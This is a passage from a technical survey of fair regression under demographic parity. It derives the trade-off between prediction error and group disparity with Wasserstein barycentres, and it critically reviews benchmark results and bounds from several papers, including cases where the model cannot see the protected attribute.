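The formula for λ takes one line. If t stands for √α, the penalised problem is to minimise (1 − t)²U + λt²U. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1/(1 + λ), so

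α = (1 + λ)⁻².

The curve is convex, so a sweep over λ reaches every point on it. Here λ has no unit, unlike with the KS gap, because U and the MSE are both in squared thousands of euros. Setting λ = 1 therefore leaves a quarter of the unfairness on every dataset. In practice the company can skip the sweep. With one trained model, its fair version and an estimate of U, it can reach any point on the curve by changing the mixture of the two models.

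Chzhen and Schreuder prefer U to the KS gap partly because U responds to the size of a disparity. Doubling every salary prediction quadruples U but leaves the KS gap unchanged. A small U also limits the KS gap, though only loosely. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the fourth root of U, so U has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound.

The PoF again depends on the noise as well as the groups. At exact parity, it would be 2 if the noise variance were 25 and 1.11 if it were 225.

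### Why the square root appears

The proof treats each group's distribution of predictions as a point in a space where distance is measured by W₂. In the salary example, the two points are 10 apart, with the barycentre midway between them. Let D = √U be the root mean squared distance from the groups to their barycentre, so D = 5 in this example.

Suppose somebody proposes new distributions that meet the cap. They have a barycentre of their own, and their root mean squared distance from it is at most √α D. Let r be the root mean squared distance between the groups' old and new positions. By the triangle inequality, the old positions are at most r + √α D from the new barycentre. They are also at least D from it, because no point is closer to them on average than their own barycentre. Therefore

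r + √α D ≥ D, so r² ≥ (1 − √α)² U.

No predictor under the cap can have a smaller excess error than this. Moving each group in a straight line a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the original barycentre attains the bound. In the example with α = 1/4, each group has to move at least 2.5, which is half its distance to the barycentre. For distributions of numbers, moving in a straight line means taking a weighted average of the two values at each rank, which is how f_α mixes m and g.

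The triangle inequality also holds for randomised predictors, so the ones Agarwal and colleagues use can't improve on this curve when there are no ties.

### Choosing the group weights

With groups of unequal size, the weights determine which group moves further. Suppose group A is only 20 per cent of the population and everything else stays the same. Chzhen and Schreuder discuss three choices, which give these results under exact parity:

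| Weights for A and B | Change for A | Change for B | Average prediction | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares, 0.2 and 0.8 | +8 | −2 | unchanged | 16 |
| Equal, 0.5 and 0.5 | +5 | −5 | −3 | 25 |
| Inverse to group shares, 0.8 and 0.2 | +2 | −8 | −6 | 52 |

The last two columns count every person once. Using group shares as weights gives the lowest error in the population, so the PoF formula with the ordinary MSE applies only to those weights. For other weights, the square-root law holds for a reweighted error.

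If the company pays what the model predicts, the choice of weights also affects its payroll. Weighting by group shares keeps the total the same, because for each person in group A who gains 8,000 euros, four people in group B lose 2,000 euros each. Chzhen and colleagues look at one matched pair instead. Anna and Ben together would earn 108,000 euros under the original predictions and 114,000 under the fair ones, so this pair costs the company 6,000 euros more. Chzhen and Schreuder illustrate the stable payroll with equal weights, but equal weights keep the payroll stable only if the groups are the same size. Here they would cut the average salary by 3,000 euros.

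In the example, weighting the groups by their shares moves the minority's predictions by 8, which gives the minority an excess error of 64, while the majority's is 4. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) shows that equal weights make the two groups' errors equal while keeping parity. In the example, this lowers the minority's excess error from 64 to 25, but raises the majority's from 4 to 25 and the population's from 16 to 25.

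### Limited data

So far the company has known m and the distributions exactly. In practice it estimates them, and the estimates add error of their own. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a lower bound that separates this error from the price of fairness. Consider any method that reliably meets the cap, whatever the population. For some population of the kind under study, its excess error will with positive probability be at least the larger of

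δₙ and (1 − √α)² U(m).

Here δₙ is the corresponding lower bound for regression with n people and no fairness constraint. It shrinks as the company collects more data, but the fairness term doesn't.

They work this out for a linear model in which a person's salary is x·β plus an amount bₛ for their group plus noise, and the features have the same distribution in every group. U is then the variance of the group amounts. Up to a constant factor, δₙ is σ²(p + K)/n for p features, K groups and noise variance σ². With 20 features, two groups and a noise variance of 75, this is 1,650/n. At α = 1/4 the fairness term is 6.25, so δₙ equals it at about 264 people. This figure is only a rough guide, because the constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

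Their method for this model also includes a safety margin. The company knows the original unfairness only approximately, so a mixture with exactly √α of the original prediction could exceed the cap. They therefore multiply √α by 1 − s/√Û, where Û is the estimated unfairness and s bounds the estimation error. If √Û is 5 and s is 1, the weight at α = 1/4 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The gap in averages is then 4 instead of 5, and the excess error is 9 instead of 6.25. If s is larger than √Û, the method enforces exact parity, because the company can't tell from the data how unfair the original model was. The calculation requires the noise level or an upper limit on it.

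*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) extends the analysis beyond linear models, for exact parity. Fukuchi measures error as the distance between an estimated predictor and the best fair one, in the worst case over a class of populations. For methods that approach parity as the data grow, this error is at least that of the best ordinary regression method. Post-processing the best ordinary method gives an error of at most a constant multiple of that method's error plus the error of estimating the transport maps, the functions that turn each group's original predictions into fair ones.

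A transport map is usually easier to estimate than the regression function because it has one input, the original prediction, while the regression function may have dozens. For maps with two degrees of smoothness, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−4/5). Where ordinary regression converges more slowly than that, parity doesn't change the speed of convergence, and a company gains most by improving its ordinary model. The earlier bound by Chzhen and colleagues gave a rate no faster than n^(−1/2) and required stronger assumptions about the predictions.

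Fukuchi's theorem requires maps that are neither too flat nor too steep, and computing his estimator of the maps is harder than sorting two lists. He suggests replacing the estimator's exact constraint with a penalty, but the convergence rate of that version is unknown.

### Other limits on the gap

Like the Price of Fairness, a relative cap doesn't reflect how unfair the original model was. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) instead caps the distance between the groups in absolute terms, so a company can set the limit in euros.

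They also compare three ways to measure the distance. W₁ is the average gap over all ranks, W₂ is the root mean squared gap, and W∞ is the largest gap at any rank. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 4 at every rank in the lower half and by 12 at every rank in the upper half. Halving each distance gives different results:

| Cap | Gap in the lower half | Gap in the upper half | Excess error |
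|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Half the original W₂ | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Half the original W₁ | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Half the original W∞ | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The W₂ cap shrinks every gap by the same proportion, as the square-root law does. The W₁ cap subtracts the same amount from every gap and stops at zero, so small gaps disappear. The W∞ cap reduces only the gaps above the limit. If the concern is a large disparity among top earners, the W∞ cap reduces it without changing anyone else's predictions.

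Wang and colleagues tested the W₂ rule in 50 simulation runs of 2,000 people each, using random forests as the original models. Halving the permitted distance removed almost half of the gap on test data and added about a quarter of the error that exact parity added. The square-root law predicts exactly a quarter, since (1 − ½)² = ¼, so it was a good approximation for these estimated models.

The choice of distance can also determine who is affected. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* compares a squared W₂ penalty with one on total variation, the largest difference between the groups' probabilities of receiving a prediction in any given set. The W₂ penalty adjusts the whole population gradually, while the total variation penalty enforces parity for only some individuals.

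### Other measures of error

The weighted average in the formula comes from squared error. A company may instead want a median salary, a forecast that outliers hardly influence, or a count such as days of sick leave. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, published a framework in January 2026 that covers these cases. Under their assumptions, the best fair predictor always has the form

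f(x, s) = Q(Fₛ(f*(x, s))),

where f* is the best unconstrained predictor for the chosen measure of error, and Q is one non-decreasing function for all groups. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so any Q satisfies parity. The fairness constraint drops out, and the company only has to find the Q with the lowest error.

They do this by first training a model for each group and converting the predictions into ranks. They then pool the groups and fit a non-decreasing curve that predicts the outcome from the rank. Unlike post-processing for squared error, this second step needs recorded outcomes.

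For Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, the fair expected count at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' expected counts. For absolute error, Q at each rank is the median of the mixture of the groups' outcome distributions, weighted by group size, and there is usually no closed formula. With an 80/20 split and little noise, this median is close to the majority's value, so the majority's predictions hardly move and the minority's move almost all the way to the majority's, compared with 80 per cent of the way under squared error.

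An earlier method for fair quantile regression, by Liu and colleagues in 2022, replaces ordinary quantile predictions with the closest fair ones in squared distance. Those predictions generally don't have the lowest quantile error among fair predictors. Feng and colleagues achieved a lower error on the Communities and Crime data while keeping the KS gap low.

The framework assumes that the outcome depends on a person's features and group only through the single number f*. This is a strong assumption for salaries, because two people can have the same median salary but very different chances of a large bonus. The theorem doesn't cover that case.

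### Are ranks comparable across groups?

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) argues that barycentre methods may be brittle because they depend on the chosen distance, are sensitive to outliers, and may work badly when one group is small or a distribution has several peaks. In the salary example, a single outlier can dominate U. If each group has 100 people and the top prediction in one is a million euros above its match in the other, that pair alone adds 0.25 × 0.01 × 1,000² = 2,500 to U, while the other 99 pairs contribute about 25. The optimal mixture shrinks every gap by the same proportion; otherwise, a company could meet a cap on U almost entirely by changing the predictions for two executives.

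A more basic objection is to matching Anna with Ben. Chzhen and colleagues justify the match by the principle that candidates with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same salary. How convincing that principle is depends on why the groups' predictions differ.

Suppose the groups have the same skills, but employers pay people in group A 10,000 euros less for the same work. This fits the linear model of Chzhen and Schreuder, where only the amount bₛ differs between groups. Anna and Ben then have equally good files. Parity replaces the two group amounts with their average, so applicants with identical files get identical predictions.

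Now suppose employers pay everyone by the same rule, but people in group B have more years of experience on average. Anna's prediction is still 49, and Carl, in group B, has an equally good file and the same prediction. After the correction, Anna gets 54 and Carl gets 44. The predictions for each group are the same as in the first case, and so are U, the trade-off curve and the PoF of 1.33. But parity now creates a difference of 10,000 euros between equally experienced applicants, whereas in the first case it removed one.

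But the difference in experience may itself result from discrimination, for instance if employers promoted group A more slowly. Parity would then be a way to compensate for it. The distributions of predictions contain no information about how the difference arose, so they can't be used to check this.

Some methods use more than the overall rank. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) moves scores part of the way to the barycentre, by a distance that can differ between subgroups, so a company could leave one subgroup's high scores alone and move another's low scores further. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) applies the same geometric argument, including the factor 1 − √α, to fairness constraints based on causes. With a causal model, the company could treat the two salary cases differently, but it would first have to decide which causes of a pay gap are legitimate.

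## The measured price on five datasets

The exact curve describes the best possible predictor, which nobody has for real data, so a designer starts from a trained model that makes errors. In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues used five datasets to compare their barycentre method with five rival methods. They applied theirs to linear regression, kernel regression and random forests of 1,000 decision trees.

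| Dataset | Outcome | Cases | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate, 0 to 1 | 1,994 communities | race |
| Law School | grade average, 0 to 1 | 20,649 students | race |
| NLSY, a US youth survey | grade average, 0 to 1 | not given | race |
| Student Performance | final grade at two Portuguese schools | 649 students | gender |
| University | average grade after one semester | 5,000 students | gender |

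For each dataset, Chzhen and colleagues trained on 70 per cent of the cases, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The University data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on them.

### One point for each method

Most of the methods have settings that affect both error and fairness. Chzhen and colleagues used cross-validation within the training data to shortlist every setting with an MSE at most 10 per cent above the lowest, then chose the one with the lowest KS gap.

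Suppose a method has three settings with MSEs of 60, 64 and 70 and KS gaps of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The MSE limit is 66, so the rule picks the second setting, although the third is far fairer and its MSE is only 6 higher. Because the rule picks one setting per method, each method contributes one point rather than a curve. The table gives the MSE and then the KS gap on test data.

| Model and method | Communities and Crime | Law School | NLSY | Student | University |
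|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unconstrained | 0.033 / 0.55 | 0.107 / 0.15 | 0.153 / 0.73 | 4.77 / 0.50 | 2.24 / 0.14 |
| Linear, Berk | 0.037 / 0.16 | 0.121 / 0.10 | 0.189 / 0.49 | 5.28 / 0.32 | 2.43 / 0.05 |
| Linear, Oneto | 0.037 / 0.14 | 0.112 / 0.07 | 0.156 / 0.50 | 5.02 / 0.23 | 2.44 / 0.05 |
| Linear, barycentre | 0.041 / 0.12 | 0.141 / 0.02 | 0.203 / 0.09 | 5.62 / 0.04 | 2.98 / 0.02 |
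| Kernel, unconstrained | 0.024 / 0.52 | 0.040 / 0.09 | 0.061 / 0.58 | 3.85 / 0.47 | 1.43 / 0.10 |
| Kernel, Oneto | 0.028 / 0.19 | 0.046 / 0.05 | 0.066 / 0.06 | 4.07 / 0.18 | 1.46 / 0.04 |
| Kernel, Pérez-Suay | 0.033 / 0.25 | 0.048 / 0.04 | 0.065 / 0.08 | 3.97 / 0.14 | 1.50 / 0.06 |
| Kernel, barycentre | 0.034 / 0.09 | 0.056 / 0.01 | 0.081 / 0.03 | 4.46 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 |
| Forest, unconstrained | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.055 / 0.55 | 3.59 / 0.45 | 1.31 / 0.10 |
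| Forest, Raff | 0.030 / 0.21 | 0.058 / 0.06 | 0.066 / 0.08 | 4.28 / 0.09 | 1.38 / 0.02 |
| Forest, Agarwal | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 1.40 / 0.02 |
| Forest, barycentre | 0.033 / 0.08 | 0.064 / 0.02 | 0.070 / 0.03 | 4.18 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

Oneto is a constrained training method by Luca Oneto and colleagues, and Raff is a method by Edward Raff and colleagues that builds fairness into how it grows decision trees. The other names refer to methods from earlier sections.

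The barycentre method has the smallest gap in every group of models and the largest error in all but one. On the youth survey, it cuts the linear model's KS gap from 0.73 to 0.09 and raises the MSE by 33 per cent. Oneto's method raises the MSE by only 2 per cent but leaves a gap of 0.50. The table has only one point per method, so it doesn't show whether a stricter setting of Oneto's method would have matched the barycentre method's gap at a lower error.

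Chzhen and colleagues list the settings they searched for the underlying models, but not the fairness weights or caps of the rival methods, so it isn't clear how strongly each rival enforced fairness. They report that their method loses 1 to 30 per cent in accuracy against the most accurate fair rival, but the smallest loss in the table is about 8 per cent.

It is more useful to pool all twelve results on one dataset and keep those that no other result dominates. On Communities and Crime, four remain, all from nonlinear models: the unconstrained forest, Oneto's kernel model, Agarwal's forest and the barycentre forest.

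### The price depends on the model

Dividing each fair model's MSE by the MSE of the unconstrained model of the same kind gives an estimate of the Price of Fairness near full parity.

| Model and method | Communities and Crime | Law School | NLSY | Student | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, barycentre | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Kernel, barycentre | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
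| Forest, barycentre | 1.65 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Forest, Agarwal | 1.45 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

On Communities and Crime, the fair forest is more accurate than the fair linear model, with an MSE of 0.033 compared with 0.041, and it matches the unconstrained linear model. Fairness increases the forest's MSE by a much larger ratio than the linear model's, mainly because the forest's starting error is lower. If both fair models are compared with the unconstrained forest, the ratios are 1.65 for the forest and 2.05 for the linear model.

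The difference nearly disappears when the increase in error is measured as a share of each model's improvement over a constant prediction. According to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, a constant prediction has an MSE of 0.055 on this dataset. The unconstrained linear model lowers that by 0.022, and imposing parity raises the model's MSE by 0.008. For the forest, the corresponding figures are 0.035 and 0.013. Both models lose a little over a third of their improvement.

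The right baseline is the model that would otherwise be used. A police department that now uses the linear model could switch to the fair forest, keep the same MSE and cut the KS gap from 0.55 to 0.08. A department that already uses the unconstrained forest would raise its MSE by 65 per cent by making the same switch. On the other four datasets, the fair forest is more accurate than the unconstrained linear model, so switching from the linear model to the fair forest could improve both accuracy and parity.

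A better model can have a higher or lower ratio. Moving from linear regression to forests raises the barycentre ratio on Communities and Crime and on Law School, but lowers it on the other three datasets. On University, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14.

### Checking the numbers against theory

The theorem of 2020 offers a test of these results: exact parity adds at least p₁p₂ times the squared difference in average outcomes to the error of the best possible predictor. Chzhen and colleagues put 970 communities in one group, with an average crime rate of 0.35, and 1,024 in the other, with an average of 0.13. Therefore

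0.486 × 0.514 × (0.35 − 0.13)² = 0.012.

The forest's MSE rose by 0.013, which is close to this minimum.

Law School fits much less well. Its linear model starts with a KS gap of 0.15. If the predictions are roughly normal in both groups, that is a difference in averages of 0.38 standard deviations. About 15 per cent of the students are non-white, so removing the difference should raise the error by about 2 per cent of the variance of the predictions. The measured increase is 0.034. That would require a variance of about 1.8, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Most of the increase must come from something other than parity, such as estimation error or the choice of settings.

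The linear models on Law School and NLSY also have suspiciously large errors. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an MSE of 0.083 if grades are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a lower MSE if they cluster in the middle. The unconstrained linear models have MSEs of 0.107 on Law School and 0.153 on NLSY. Either the outcomes are on a different scale from the one Chzhen and colleagues describe, or these models predict worse than a constant, in which case the ratio of 1.33 on NLSY compares two models that are not worth using.

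Even a perfectly fair model shows a KS gap on a finite test set. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the average gap due to chance is about

0.87 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

On Communities and Crime this is 0.07, so the fair forest's gap of 0.08 is about as good as a test of this size can show. On Student Performance, with about 195 students in each test set, it is at least 0.12. The barycentre method's reported gaps there are only 0.02 to 0.04, possibly because Chzhen and colleagues computed the ranks from the test students' own data. Their method allows this, but they don't say they did it.

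The barycentre method's results are therefore most trustworthy on Communities and Crime. Researchers also disagree more about what the groups are in this dataset than in any of the others.

### Who belongs to which group

The groups of 970 and 1,024 communities come from a split by the percentage of Black residents. Berk and colleagues report a smaller group of 227 communities in the same data. They describe these as the communities where the percentage of Black people is higher than that of white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic people, and they name the columns they compared, including blackPerCap and whitePerCap.

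But these columns don't contain population shares. The dataset's documentation in the UCI repository, a public archive of datasets, defines blackPerCap as the per-capita income of African Americans. Their share of the population is in a different column, racepctblack. The documentation also explains that each column was rescaled separately to run from 0 to 1, so comparing a community's whitePerCap with its blackPerCap isn't meaningful.

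If Berk and colleagues used the columns they name, their smaller group consists of communities where Black residents' income ranks high on its own scale compared with the other groups' incomes on theirs. This group has no clear interpretation, and it isn't a group of mainly Black communities. Their curve for this dataset would still be a correct trade-off for the groups they formed, but it wouldn't measure the price of fairness between communities with different racial makeup. The steady rise in price they found on Communities and Crime therefore can't be compared with the ratios of 1.24 to 1.65.

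Group size alone can change the price considerably. Suppose the average crime rates still differed by 0.22, but the smaller group had 227 communities instead of 970. The product p₁p₂ would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, and equalising the averages would add 0.005 to the MSE instead of 0.012. For a model with an MSE of 0.020, the ratio would fall from 1.61 to 1.24. The difference in crime rates would have to be 0.35 to restore the original price.

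Other studies grouped the communities differently. Agarwal and colleagues, like *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, separated communities with a white majority from the rest, while Feng and colleagues formed four groups by predominant race. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, used no groups. They described each community by ten percentages: four for race and ethnicity, four for age, one for foreign-born residents and one for people with limited English. Their measure of unfairness is the variance of the average prediction across these profiles, so it covers age and immigration as well as race, but it detects only differences in average predictions.

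### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (May 2026) gives the most informative recent comparison because it reports the error of fully constrained models relative to an unconstrained one. The table shows results for the barycentre method applied to linear regression, with the protected attribute as an input, over ten random splits.

| Dataset | Outcome | Groups | MSE ratio | Share of the KS gap left |
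|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | white majority or not | 1.64 | 17% |
| Law School | first-year grade average | white or not | 1.03 | 13% |
| Adult | age | gender | 1.01 | 10% |

The 2026 study confirms that parity raises error substantially on Communities and Crime. Its ratio of 1.64 is well above the 2020 linear model's 1.24 and almost equal to the forest's 1.65. A more accurate base model helps to explain the higher ratio. The study's MSEs imply that its unconstrained linear model had an error of about 0.022 to 0.024, much lower than the 0.033 in 2020 and close to the forest's 0.020. The different grouping may also have contributed.

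On Law School, the new result is an increase of 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points across the splits, which contradicts the 32 per cent reported in 2020. Only the newer figure is in line with the rough calculation from the KS gap, so it is the better estimate for this dataset.

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares six ways of repairing the data before training, and the error varied widely between them. On Communities and Crime, the MSE was 0.0182 without repair and between 0.0182 and 0.0424 with it, or 1.00 to 2.33 times the unrepaired MSE. NormFlow was the method that added no error, but it isn't necessarily the best. On the Adult data with gender as the protected attribute, it kept the most accuracy of the six but left the largest disparity.

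*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) tested methods for continuous protected attributes and found very mixed results across datasets. On a dataset of travel times to work, most methods did no better than a dummy model that ignores the features, even without a fairness penalty, so a low price of fairness on that dataset would mean little.

The largest of the recent comparisons, by Petrulionyte and colleagues, covers 21 datasets with 11 random seeds each. They set three caps on unfairness for each dataset and counted how often each method had the lowest test error among those that met the cap. One of their own two methods won most often at all three caps. Win rates don't show how much error fairness added. The results also can't be used to estimate the typical price of fairness, because Petrulionyte and colleagues began with 105 datasets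 and kept only those where removing the influence of the protected attributes clearly made predictions worse. They also chose those attributes from the ordinary numerical features, so most of the 21 tasks have no real social groups.

Their separate test on Communities and Crime compares whole curves. All the methods had similar errors under loose caps. Under strict caps, a penalty on linear correlation reached the lowest unfairness but had a much larger error than the other methods. Over most of the range, the 2017 kernel penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues did about as well as the two new methods, which train neural networks.

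## Prices when the model may not see the protected attribute

The exact curve assumes that the company knows each applicant's group when it predicts a salary, but often it doesn't. Applicants may decline to state their race, or the company may never have asked. The law can also limit the use of this information. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) cites the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based on race, religious belief and similar data. Leaving the attribute out of the model does not make its predictions fair, because other features, such as geographic location (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025), carry some of the same information.

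The rank-matching formula can't be used without the protected attribute, because it needs an applicant's rank within their own group. Anna and Carl both had a predicted salary of 49, and the formula gave Anna 54 and Carl 44 because they belong to different groups. A company that doesn't know an applicant's group can't tell which value to use.

The university could guess each applicant's group from the rest of the file and apply the formula to the guess. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows by counterexample that this can leave a gap between groups. In a version with grades, two groups are equally large, and applications predict grades perfectly. One group's grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the other's from 50 to 100. An applicant with a grade above 50 is twice as likely to come from the second group, so the university guesses that everyone above 50 belongs to it. After the correction,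 a quarter of the first group and half of the second have a predicted grade of at least 62.5. The correction should have reduced the KS gap from 0.50 to zero, but reduced it only to 0.25.

### Zhao's lower bound

Zhao proves a limit on the accuracy of any predictor that satisfies exact parity between two groups. For squared error it is

RMSE(A) + RMSE(B) ≥ W₂(outcomes in A, outcomes in B),

where each RMSE is computed within one group. The proof uses the triangle inequality. To get from A's outcomes to B's, one can go from A's outcomes to A's predictions, then to B's predictions, then to B's outcomes. Under parity the middle step has length zero. Each of the other two steps is at most the group's RMSE, because pairing every person's prediction with that person's own outcome is one possible matching, and the Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest.

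The theorem makes few assumptions. Outcomes must lie between −1 and 1 and have bounded densities. The result extends to more than two groups by averaging over pairs, and to other measures of error. With absolute error, for example, the two groups' average errors must add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes.

In the salary example the distance is 10. Without noise, the best fair aware predictor would be off by 5 for everybody, so the two RMSEs would add up to exactly 10. With the noise variance of 75, each RMSE is 10 and the sum is 20, but the bound is still 10. Zhao's second version, for noisy outcomes and approximate parity, subtracts twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable RMSEs from the distance between their best predictors. Here that gives 10 − 2 × (8.7 + 8.7), which is negative, so it rules nothing out. This version would be informative only if the noise variance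 were below 6.25.

The bound is also loose for groups of unequal size. Zhao shows that the RMSE over the whole population is at least the smaller group's share times the distance. If group A is 20 per cent of the population, the bound gives an MSE of at least 4, while the exact aware price is 16. Because the bound depends on group size, Zhao warns that a low overall error can hide a large error for a small minority, and recommends judging models by the unweighted average of the two groups' errors.

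The experiment used 1,823 law students, with gender as the protected attribute and undergraduate grade average as the outcome. Zhao trained a small neural network with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between women's and men's representations in its last hidden layer, and repeated each setting five times.

| Weight on the penalty | Error | KS gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.034 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.222 |
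| 1 | 0.030 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.048 |

Parity seems to reduce accuracy very little here. Zhao suggests that the error is lower at a weight of 1 because the training method also limits the size of the network's weights. But the test set has only about 365 students, so even a perfectly fair model would show a gap of about 0.09 by chance. The average gap of 0.048 is smaller than that, which may mean that some of the networks predicted nearly the same grade for everyone. If so, the ordinary network was not much more accurate than a constant prediction, and parity could not raise its error much.

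### Do unaware predictors pay less?

Zhao also claims that, without noise, parity has a lower price for an unaware predictor than for an aware one. Zhao argues that the aware predictor starts from a lower error and that, under parity, both choose from the same set of predictors. The second premise is wrong. An aware predictor can ignore the group, so the aware set contains every unaware predictor as well as those that use the group. The best fair aware predictor is therefore always at least as accurate as the best fair unaware one, although parity could still raise the unaware predictor's error by less, relative to its own starting point.

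The price of parity is sometimes lower when the model can't use the protected attribute. In the earlier example, the groups have equal skills but group A is paid less, and parity raises the aware predictor's MSE from 75 to 100. If an applicant's file contains no information about the group, the unaware predictor can't account for the pay difference, so its MSE is 100 even without the parity constraint. Its predictions already satisfy parity, so its price is zero, but it is no more accurate than the fair aware predictor.

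Now take the other case, where the pay gap comes from group B's greater experience, and suppose that experience is the only feature in the file. Knowing the group no longer improves the forecast, so both predictors start at 75. The aware one again rises to 100. To find the unaware price, let

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/p(A) − P(B | x)/p(B),

where p is a group's share of the population. Δ is zero for a file that is equally common in both groups, positive for one more common in A and negative for one more common in B. For any unaware predictor f, the difference between the groups' average predictions equals the average of f(x)Δ(x). The cheapest way to close a gap of size G in the averages is to change each prediction in proportion to Δ, and this adds

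G² / E[Δ²]

to the MSE. In the example, E[Δ²] is about 1.17, so equal averages alone add about 86. Predicting 50 for everyone adds 89 and satisfies full parity.

| | Aware MSE, before and after parity | Unaware MSE, before and after parity |
|---|---|---|
| Files contain no information about the group | 75, then 100 | 100, then 100 |
| Experience alone determines expected pay | 75, then 100 | 75, then 161 to 164 |

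The second row contradicts Zhao's claim, and removing the noise would not change the increases. The proof is flawed because it compares the exact aware price with a lower bound on the unaware price, and the true unaware price can be far above that bound.

Now suppose experience differs so little between the groups that their average salaries are only 100 euros apart. By the formula, exact parity adds 0.0025 to the aware model's MSE but about 64 to the unaware model's, which cancels nearly all the reduction in MSE from using experience. Almost every file is equally likely to come from either group, so any change to the predictions affects both groups almost equally, and closing even a tiny gap takes large changes. An unaware model should therefore almost never aim for exact parity when a small gap would be acceptable.

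### Cancelling what the groups have in common

Divol and Gaucher characterise the best unaware predictor under exact parity for two groups. They start from the fact that people with the same file always get the same prediction. If 50 members of A and 10 members of B share a file, 10 people from each group cancel out, and only the surplus of 40 from A can create a disparity. Parity then requires that some surplus members of B, who have other files, receive the same prediction.

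Suppose each group has 100 people and there are three kinds of file.

| File | People in A | People in B | Δ | Average salary | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 1.33 | 42 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | −0.67 | 54 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 52 |

File 3 creates no disparity and keeps its prediction. Files 1 and 2 have surpluses of 40 on opposite sides, so they must share one prediction. File 2 belongs to twice as many people as file 1, so the best shared value lies closer to 54 than to 42. In general, if η is the average outcome for a file, two matched files receive

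y = (|Δ₂|η₁ + |Δ₁|η₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The files that reveal less about the group move less, because there are more people behind each unit of surplus.

With thousands of different files, the company also has to decide which ones to match. Each possible pair has the cost

(η₁ − η₂)² / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|),

and the best predictor comes from the matching of the two surpluses with the lowest total cost. This is an optimal transport problem, like the one behind the barycentre, but each file now has two coordinates, η and Δ, instead of one. Matching equal ranks no longer solves it, and there is no general formula, so a computer has to find the matching. Divol and Gaucher prove that the solution is unique and needs no randomisation as long as Δ doesn't determine η. That condition fails when experience is the only feature, but realistic files usually contain enough other information to satisfy it.

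### Moving everyone a little or some people all the way

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* extends this solution to partial parity, with the fairness weight λ on a penalty that compares the two surpluses. Under the squared Wasserstein-2 penalty, the gap between two matched files shrinks to

(η₁ − η₂) / (1 + λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)).

Setting λ = 0.5 halves the gap between files 1 and 2 from 12 to 6, with predictions of 46 and 52. The excess error is 7.2, a quarter of the 28.8 that exact parity adds. In the aware case, |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| is the same for every pair, so all gaps shrink by the same proportion, which is the square-root law. In the unaware case, the sum varies, and gaps shrink fastest between files that clearly reveal the group.

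The total variation penalty counts how many people have no counterpart with the same prediction, so moving two predictions closer together does not reduce it unless they become equal. A matched pair merges if the ratio (η₁ − η₂)²/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|) is at most λ, and otherwise both predictions stay where they were. For files 1 and 2 the ratio is 72. At λ = 50 they would keep their predictions of 42 and 54, while a similar pair 6 apart, with a ratio of 18, would merge.

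The paper links the Wasserstein penalty to egalitarianism, since nearly everyone bears part of the correction, and the total variation penalty to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is for people to have enough. The second label is too favorable, because people with the largest disparities are the last to get any correction. A company worried about those disparities should avoid this penalty. In the experiments, the Wasserstein penalty also gave better trade-offs, even when total variation was the measure of unfairness.

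### The algorithm and its measured prices

The method, called FAUST, is a form of post-processing:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome from the file and another to predict the group.
2. Take a sample of people whose groups are known, and compute η and Δ for each of them.
3. Separate the people with positive Δ from those with negative Δ, and weight each person by the size of Δ.
4. Compute the cost of every pair and find the cheapest matching.
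5. Give each person the fair prediction that follows from the matching, averaged over partners if there are several.
6. Train a random forest to predict these values from η and Δ, and use it for new applicants.

The company needs to know each person's group to build the correction but not to apply it. The matching step becomes slow on large samples. The whole procedure took 15 seconds for 10,000 people and 45 minutes for 50,000. Splitting a sample of 200,000 into batches of 500 cut the matching time to about four seconds, and the MSE was only 0.1 per cent higher than with batches of 10,000.

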